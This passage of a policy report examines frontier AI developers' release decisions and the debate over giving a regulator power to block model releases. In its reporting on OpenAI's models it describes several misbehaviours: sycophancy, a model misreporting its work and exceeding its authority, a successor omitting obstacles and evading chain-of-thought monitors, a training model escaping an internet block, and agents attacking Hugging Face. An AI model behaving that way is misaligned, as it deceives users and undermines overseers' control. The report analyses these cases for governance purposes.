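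| Federal Trade Commission | Bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices | Mainly after release | Deception, or substantial harm that consumers cannot avoid and benefits do not outweigh | Orders against facial-recognition products; none known against a frontier release |
| State attorneys general | Sue, seek penalties or injunctions, and in some states prosecute | Mainly after release | Breach of consumer, AI or criminal law | Terms for OpenAI's restructuring; a Florida criminal investigation of OpenAI |

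## How have developers' own release decisions held up?

Developers have held back some models to their own disadvantage and launched others despite doubts among their own staff. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each limited, delayed or cancelled a release, citing safety. The delays whose length is known lasted about two months or less. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Outsiders can't work out how often companies heed internal warnings, because too much happens in private.

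### Three older cases

The earliest well-documented failures date from 2022 to 2025. The companies have since replaced the models and changed their review procedures, but these cases are still useful because insiders or the companies described what happened before launch.

In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had reportedly run the tests with an unreleased version of GPT-4 and without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model in the tests. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed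 the tests beforehand.

A review board can't refuse a launch it doesn't know about. According to Kokotajlo, the board also did nothing to stop the wider rollout once it found out. There is no public evidence that the Indian tests seriously harmed anyone, so the case is better evidence of how easily a company could bypass its own procedure than of the model's danger.

The second case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. Employees told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team said that staff had completed the tests but that the schedule was too tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

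Nobody has identified a catastrophic risk in GPT-4o that a longer test would have caught, so the reports are evidence of pressure on the testers but do not show that the release was a mistake. Still, a fixed launch date makes a bad result harder to act on, because someone has to cancel an event the rest of the company is expecting.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clearer mistake, and the company published a detailed account of it. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

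The fault came from several changes that had each looked helpful. One of them added a reward in post-training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before the launch. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users while others kept the old one (an A/B test), and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the positive results. The company launched the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

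OpenAI later said that this was the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. This was a sensible change because the evidence that outweighed the testers' doubts was also evidence that the product would be popular, and a company under commercial pressure will easily believe such evidence.

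### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the general public. The company knew the model was unusually good at hacking. MacRumors (2026) names Apple as one of the partners and reports that Anthropic limited access because Mythos could exploit the vulnerabilities it found.

UK AISI's published tests later supported Anthropic's description of the model's abilities, so the company was responding to a real danger. The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially, because it could still work with large companies and because news that a model is too dangerous for general release advertises how capable it is. But the company gave up ordinary sales of its strongest model. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model from the Mythos line, to the public with stronger safeguards.

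### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of concerns about hacking. Four months earlier, Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos, but OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development.

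A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Expert-led tests helped convince OpenAI that Astra qualified. The model successfully attacked a web browser, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine.

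OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, which it attributed to the Hugging Face break-in. It paused larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to receive it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

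OpenAI therefore released Astra widely but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. This restriction works only if safeguards stop everyone else from getting the same help. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into assisting with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse.

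The safeguards also had drawbacks for OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" from monitoring customers' use of Astra. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before the model continued, while a task running through the API would stop.

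OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes the limit on the model's June preview to a request from the US government, so the preview doesn't belong among these cases of voluntary restraint.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, or went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

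Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work. According to Jain, customers want a model that keeps trying when a task gets difficult, but a more persistent model may also be more willing to ignore a limit that keeps it from finishing.

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update despite its testers' doubts about the model's behaviour. Seventeen months later, it held back a more valuable product over faults in the same general area. The later decision is the best public evidence that OpenAI will cancel a release because of how a model behaves, though it was easier in one respect because staff had test results as well as impressions.

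The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company often presents new products. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. On 20 September a different model, still in training, had got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. The company then paused other work with its most capable models. It would have been hard to defend releasing a model known to exceed its authority just days after that incident, so the cancellation might not predict what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

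OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. In some tests, the new model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought.

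These findings don't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 might still have been much more honest than the cancelled model. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and limited the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small, separately approved group. But OpenAI has not published a number for Jain's "bar", so readers can't tell how much honesty it required of either model.

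### Meta's delay, and what the four decisions cost

There is much less evidence about Meta. The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The example helped his argument that companies could handle the problem individually. Without the test results behind the delay, outsiders have little way to tell it from an ordinary engineering delay.

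| Decision | Who is publicly linked to it | What the company held back | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic as a company | General release; the public got Fable 5 about two months later | Lost general sales, with no published estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI as a company | The launch, which came 27 days after the first public warning; advanced security work for most users | Delayed training, extra computing and interruptions for customers |
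| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Saachi Jain explained the decision | The whole release; a successor came out seven weeks later | A planned October launch |
| Muse, 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg described the delay | A release, for an unclear period | Unknown |

None of these public accounts identifies who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes that decision, but Jain may have been explaining someone else's choice. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's safety committee asked for either Astra decision or only reviewed what management had already chosen.

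The delays did not obviously damage the companies' prospects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, though it had postponed its stock market listing until the following year. Bloomberg does not attribute the postponement to safety.

These cases show that a leading developer can accept a delay of several weeks, and sometimes abandon a version of a model. They provide much less evidence of how a developer would respond to a warning that required a year's delay, or to one that came when a rival was about to take its customers.

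### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A company can also avoid a conflict between its safety rules and its plans by changing the rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Many companies did not publish a log of changes with reasons, so outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a lowered standard.

The most important example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. From 2023, the policy committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to make it safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment, though Anthropic did publish its reasons. The company now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says it would still delay development, but only if it considered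 itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It argued that it would also lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models, so its pause could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, then its Responsible Scaling Officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone.

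Anthropic also gave as a reason that tests were too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed some of the thresholds. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped when it wrote the original policy, it said, and some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against the best-resourced state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve without government help.

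Critics object that a promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to. Competition was already one such reason in 2023, and the pledge was supposed to hold in spite of it. By removing the pledge as its models became more dangerous, Anthropic gave outsiders a reason to doubt its next commitment. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, approved of the plans for more public reporting. But he told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

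The new condition may also apply only rarely. Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead, and the leading companies are often close in capability. Mowshowitz reports that Epoch AI's index of overall capability put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "neck and neck" in November. On that measure, Anthropic would not have had the lead its policy requires before it must consider a delay.

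Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A related clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the relaxation publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

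Events later in 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview within about two months of dropping the pledge, so it could still hold back a product without a rule forcing it to. But limiting a finished model to selected partners requires less sacrifice than stopping work on the next one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on. OpenAI's pause weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop alone. But OpenAI resumed some of the work after two weeks and restarted its main large training run on 28 August. Anthropic's argument is more persuasive for a pause of many months.

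Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. His call is compatible with version 3.0, since both are based on the view that companies need to slow down together. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to the financial pressure against slowing down, citing an estimate by The Information that Anthropic had entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months. A company with commitments that large would find a long pause very expensive, regardless of its policy.

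### The warnings outsiders never hear about

Outsiders can count the holds that developers announce, but they don't know how many serious warnings staff raised, so they can't calculate how often management acted on them. Suppose two companies each announce four holds in a year, each in response to a serious warning from staff. If staff raised five such warnings at the first company and 40 at the second, the first acted on 80% of them and the second on 10%, yet the two companies look equally careful from outside.

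The known mistakes are also an incomplete sample. Users noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI had to explain it. The Indian tests became widely known only because a former employee spoke to a newspaper more than a year later, and Microsoft at first denied his account. If a company overrules a warning and nothing visibly goes wrong, the public will probably never learn of the warning. In some of those cases the warning would have been mistaken and the company right to continue, but in others the danger would have been real and simply happened not to cause harm.

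Employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that could cost them their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but confidentiality rules and worries about finding future work in a small industry can still discourage people from describing a decision they opposed.

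Companies can also hold back a model without telling anyone, which would make them look less careful than they are. OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested two delays, and the public learned of them only because the committee's chair testified in court.

The missing evidence matters because these private decisions still largely govern frontier AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary company commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. Its test of accountability has three conditions: others can observe what an organisation did, a competent body can require it to justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. An announcement that a company has held back a model meets only part of the first condition, since the company chooses which decisions outsiders can observe.

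Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each important decision before they act on it, including who challenged it and whether management overruled them. An independent supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary. They caution against scoring companies by the number of releases they stop, because a company could raise that number by scheduling launches it never expected to make and then cancelling them. They think the number of decisions that changed after someone objected would be more informative, because a good objection can lead a company to fix a model long before anyone needs to stop its release.

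## Should an outside body be able to block a release?

Giving an outside body the power to block releases is worthwhile if a bad release would do much more harm than a wrongly blocked one, and if the body would rarely block a release by mistake. Supporters think AI already meets the first condition. Opponents doubt that an outside body can meet the second, and many also expect politicians to use the power for other purposes.

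The proposals differ on whether a model can be released before the regulator decides. A veto holds the release until the regulator approves it, while a narrower blocking power lets it go ahead unless the regulator finds grounds to stop it. A veto protects people better against a danger that nobody has looked for, but it does more damage if the regulator is slow.

### The case for outside control

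The oldest argument is that a release can be good for the developer but bad overall, because much of the harm can fall on other people. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI needs guardrails so that innovation does not impose excessive "negative externalities", which are harms to people outside a deal. A developer and its customers share most of the benefits of a new model, but if a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm.

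Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants an international authority modelled on drug control. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give the authority evidence comparing the model's expected benefits with its possible damage, according to Libnanews' *AI*.

Another option is to make companies pay for harm afterwards. Bullock (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that combines compulsory insurance, punitive damages and strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was not careless. A developer that expected to pay would have its own reason to hold back a dangerous model. This could work well for moderate harms that a court can trace to one product, but it works less well for a catastrophe, because a court can't collect more than the company and its insurers have.

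The second argument is that a company that waits alone is at a competitive disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. A rule that binds every competitor removes much of this disadvantage, so a company might reasonably want a regulator that could block the company's own model.

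A national rule doesn't bind foreign competitors, though. Steven Koonin is a physicist at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he expects countries to follow international limits on AI when that requires little sacrifice and to abandon them otherwise. He thinks open societies would visibly comply, while nobody could check whether authoritarian states did. This is a serious objection to relying on a global agreement. But much of the competitive pressure on American developers comes from other American developers, and an American rule would cover all of them.

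Supporters of an outside power to block releases also object that the people at risk have no say. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the current system to a football match in which the players call their own fouls. A legislature could instead decide how much risk the public should bear, and an agency could apply that decision to each model.

An agency does not automatically represent the public either. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA director uses a secret benchmark to decide which models the voluntary review covers. Many people affected by an American release live in other countries and cannot vote for the officials who control it. The argument about consent is therefore much stronger for a regulator that publishes its reasons and answers to a court or legislature.

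#### Is a formal process better than improvising?

After the events of June 2026, supporters could also argue that the government will intervene anyway and should do so under proper rules. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticise controlling AI with laws written for other industries and purposes. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces safety testing.

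Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, makes the fullest case for compulsory review in *Check Before Launch* (2026). He wants an independent evaluation of whether each new frontier model is safe to release, and a ban on releasing any that fails. He also wants decisions to be limited in time and reversible where possible. He argues that the White House already has a standing veto in practice, although developers can still launch without permission.

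Opponents could answer that a new law might not end the improvising. Unless Congress also limited the export-control power, a company could pass an official safety review and still receive a Commerce Department letter the next day.

The other alternative is to keep testing voluntary. In May 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* proposed that developers share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI before release. The cybersecurity agency CISA could then help other organisations prepare. This would need no new legal authority and might help companies avoid stricter rules. But the government tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still restricted the model in June, so voluntary testing does not reliably prevent a sudden intervention.

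### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic called for a legal power to block AI models on 10 June 2026, two days before the US government restricted two of the company's models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that transparency laws are no longer enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would have to submit their models for testing by a qualified third party, and the government could block or reverse the release of models that posed unacceptable risks.

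Amodei would limit the power to block a release to four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He says he did not call for this power in 2023 or 2024 because the risks were still unclear, and a law written too early could have created pointless paperwork without addressing the real dangers.

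The company's accompanying framework is less definite about how the power should work. Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers a set of options, including an agency that could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
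4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first. They could also let it act only on one of the four grounds, and not on its own assessment of the risk.

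Anthropic repeated its support for a blocking power on 12 June, when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its statement on the government's order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet those standards.

Anthropic could easily have dropped the idea that day, so the statement is some evidence that the company means it. But the process Anthropic prefers would have made the June order much harder to issue. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the bill would allow a block only for an "imminent" risk, which sounds narrower than the "significant" risk in the June framework.

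The leading developers disagree on this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, included an evaluator that could not block a deployment.

### The case against

#### Nobody has an agreed test for a safe model

Koonin thinks that requiring models to pass formal safety tests before release probably won't work, because the risks are so broad, people use models so flexibly and the technology changes so quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that even the administration did not seem to know what standards would satisfy it. Ben Lorica raises the same problem in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) about a plan to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious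 about new regulation, finds the plan practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough.

A badly chosen standard could block nearly every release. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if regulators withdrew every model in which someone found one narrow jailbreak, they would halt essentially all new releases.

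Developers face the same uncertainty, however, and they release models anyway. Someone has to decide, and currently that is usually the company that makes money from the release. Without a good test, there is as much reason to distrust a company's confident approval as a regulator's confident refusal.

A regulator can also enforce some requirements without a complete test of safety. Officials could check the first three grounds in Anthropic's framework by looking at the reports, the evaluator's qualifications and the access the company provided. These checks would catch a company that avoided proper scrutiny, but not a dangerous model whose developer had followed every step.

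#### Governments lack the staff and could be slow

Sexton admits that the United States is not ready to run the system he wants. He puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year (the Associated Press reported $10 million) and wants at least $100 million. He also acknowledges that companies release models every few months, while agencies can take years. One of his examples is a sunscreen ingredient that the American medicines regulator approved in 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia started using it.

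Amodei unintentionally supports this objection in his essay. He complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that AI-assisted discoveries could overwhelm regulators. He wants drug regulators to become less sceptical while AI developers face tougher rules. He defends the difference by arguing that AI will quickly create unfamiliar dangers but may make new medicines safer and more predictable. But an AI regulator could also keep old, cautious rules for too long.

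Congress could fix the budget fairly easily, since $100 million is less than the cost of developing one leading model. Hiring people who understand these models and have no stake in them is harder. Private evaluators could do some of the work, but Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Until it does, a fixed maximum wait, which De Mooy proposed for the voluntary review, would limit the damage from delay. However, a company could then benefit if an overloaded regulator ran out of time.

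#### Officials could demand political favours

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that a narrow safety check can expand beyond safety. He points to China's filing system, which began in 2022 as a duty to register algorithms. Regulators later started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety. Loesel imagines American officials first asking a company to show that its model will not help build a cyber weapon, and years later asking why the model disagrees with federal policy.

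The Cato Institute also argued in October that, without a specific law, a president could punish a company for a model that was "too woke" and call it a safety decision. It noted that Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, had said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

These arguments are strong against letting officials decide in secret, but weaker against a power that Congress limits to a few physical and cyber dangers, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress, which is just as worried about abuse by the president, wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. That power would be subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

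Loesel's worry about gradual expansion still applies, because a later Congress could add conditions and officials could interpret the existing ones broadly. But Cato's own account shows that the president can intervene in release decisions even if Congress refuses to pass a law. A statute might give officials more power in some cases while making the power they already use easier to challenge.

#### Large companies could use the rules against smaller ones

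A big developer can hire lawyers, pay for extra tests and keep engineers in Washington to answer questions. It can also go on selling its existing models while a regulator examines a newcomer's first one. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

Anthropic proposes to exempt most companies. Its rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would protect start-ups, universities and small businesses, but it would do less for a well-funded challenger, which could pass the spending threshold before it had many customers.

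#### Foreign and open-weight models would escape

Koonin argues that no country can control AI development the way inspectors try to control nuclear weapons. Inspectors can visit nuclear plants and count materials, but a model is a set of files that someone can copy in seconds. From outside, a data centre training a model looks much like a data centre forecasting the weather. He concludes that domestic oversight can make a country's companies more transparent and accountable but cannot constrain development worldwide.

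This is a better argument against a ban on development than against control over releases. A regulator can tell that a company is selling a chatbot to the public without finding a hidden data centre. It could stop an American launch and block a foreign company from selling to Americans. It would have much more trouble stopping Americans from downloading weights published abroad.

A veto might delay a danger rather than prevent it. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, blocking a leading closed model could give hospitals and software companies several months to repair weaknesses. The delay helps only if they use it to make those repairs, and it shrinks if foreign developers catch up or Americans switch to a less protected foreign model.

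#### Approval could make people too confident

Customers might assume that an approved model is safe and take fewer precautions. After an accident, a company might cite the approval to argue that it had done enough. Sexton agrees that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after release.

A regulator could reduce this problem by announcing only that it has found no grounds to block a model, rather than certifying the model as safe, though customers may still hear only that the government allowed the release. Lawmakers can also let people sue the developer of a model that has passed review. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law.

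#### The danger may begin before release

A release follows many earlier decisions, potentially hundreds according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, such as which training environments to filter and which incidents to treat as minor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during evaluations, so a veto over public releases would not have stopped them. A 2025 paper that Ball co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment proposed regulating large AI developers as organisations instead of concentrating on individual models.

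Regulators could combine the two approaches. Under one of Anthropic's options, an agency could stop a developer from deploying further models until the developer corrected its violations. This would give a company that wanted to sell its next model a financial reason to run its internal work properly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a government willing to block models with dangerous hacking abilities could also restrict internal work directly, by prohibiting companies from fully automating AI development. Officials would need to know much more about a company's daily work to enforce such a ban than to stop a public launch.

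### Fable 5 as evidence for both sides

Sexton and the Cato Institute draw opposite lessons from the June order. Sexton uses it to argue for compulsory vetting. He writes that officials acted after another company told them about a jailbreak, not because a systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 more dangerous than other models. They took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. He argues that a proper process would treat equally capable models the same way.

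Cato argues that the same order shows why the public should worry about officials who can remove a model. The government gave little justification, and Cato says a company cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. That is overstated, because one of Anthropic's customers did sue, though no court ruled on the order. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had shown it could stop a model but had not settled who should make that decision or what evidence should justify it.

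The case is good evidence against secret and unpredictable intervention, which both Sexton and Cato oppose, but much weaker evidence about how a regulator with published rules would behave. A statutory agency might have ignored the jailbreak, asked for a quick repair, or made the same decision and documented it better.

If Congress had adopted the strictest limits in Anthropic's framework, officials could have acted on the jailbreak only if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation had found significant risk. Those limits would have kept a useful model online if the flaw was minor, as Anthropic said, but would have slowed an urgent response if it amounted to something like a cyber weapon, as the government said. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could allow emergency restrictions that expire unless a court upholds them. This would reduce the risks of restricting a model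 needlessly and of responding too slowly, but would not remove either.

### What regulators of other dangerous products can measure

Supporters of a veto often compare AI with products that already need approval. Sexton mentions medicines, nuclear energy and cars. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them later. New medicines, airliners and nuclear plants do need approval, but their regulators can measure things that AI testers can't.

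| Product | What the regulator can measure | Why a frontier model is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The ingredients, the dose, and how patients fare compared with similar patients who did not take the drug | People use a model for almost anything, and there is no standard dose |
| Aircraft | The loads a wing can bear, how metal weakens with use, and how the aircraft handles at set speeds and heights | Engineers have no comparable physical laws for predicting what a model will do between the tested cases |
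| Nuclear plants | Temperature, pressure, radiation and the condition of equipment at one site | A model can run in many places, connected to different tools |

AI testers also have to deal with deliberate misuse on a large scale, whereas an aviation regulator does not have to assume that thousands of passengers will spend months looking for ways to crash the aircraft. And unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

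Medicines differ less from AI models than Koonin suggests when he describes them as products with testable mechanisms. Regulators have approved many useful drugs based on what happened to patients, before scientists understood how the drugs worked. Clinical trials often involve only a few thousand people, so they can miss rare side effects, just as AI tests miss rare faults. Medicines regulators therefore monitor drugs after approval and withdraw some of them. AI regulators could do the same with hosted models, but not with published weights.

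#### How approval worked before the tests were good

These regulators began working before they had reliable tests, with mixed results. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The agency had no standard test for harm to unborn children. Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence, and this delayed approval until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961.

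Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, could make a good decision without a mature test because she had the power to delay approval and the manufacturer had to answer her questions. But the manufacturer had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, which the approval rule did not cover, and some American children were born with defects. A veto over AI releases could leave a similar gap if it did not cover developers' internal use of their models.

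The Comet, the first jet airliner to enter passenger service, shows how approval can fail. British authorities certified it in 1952. Its maker had tested whether the metal would last by pressurising a section of the cabin thousands of times, but extra pressure applied earlier had strengthened that section, so the result was misleading. The government withdrew the aircraft's certificate only after two Comets had broken up in flight in early 1954, killing people on board. Investigators then repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a tank of water until it failed, which gave aviation a much better test.

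Early nuclear regulators had a conflict of interest as well as weak evidence. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 1956 its own safety advisers said they had too little information to be sure that a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission allowed construction anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped. Congress separated promotion from licensing in 1974. An AI regulator that also had to help American companies beat China could face similar pressure.

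Other industries started with something smaller than a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for everyone else. Banks, for example, agreed to be supervised before the law required it.

These histories weaken the argument that governments must wait for perfect tests. They also weaken supporters' comparison of AI with airliners and medicines, because part of today's trust in those products comes from decades of learning from deaths. Learning that way would be unacceptable if the worst AI accidents could be much larger than a plane crash. That is a reason to start cautiously, but an early regulator would still lack the knowledge that comes from experience.

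### A reviewer who makes mistakes

An example shows when a fallible reviewer would do more good than harm. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the danger of real models. Suppose developers propose to release 100 models, 5 of which are unacceptably dangerous. A reviewer catches 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Reviewer flags the model | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
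|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable models | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Acceptable models | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

On average, the reviewer blocks 3.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and misses 1.5 dangerous ones. Almost three-quarters of the blocks are mistakes, but the review can still be worthwhile if the dangerous models would do enough damage.

Let H be the average harm avoided by blocking an unacceptable model, and C the average cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable one. That cost includes the benefits that users lose as well as the developer's lost sales. Blocking the flagged models pays if:

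3.5 × H > 9.5 × C

H must therefore be more than about 2.7 times C. If a wrong block costs $100 million, each right block must prevent more than about $270 million of harm on average. If a government blocked all 100 models without a reviewer, H would have to be 19 times C, so even this error-prone reviewer makes blocking much easier to justify.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes one figure and keeps the others the same.

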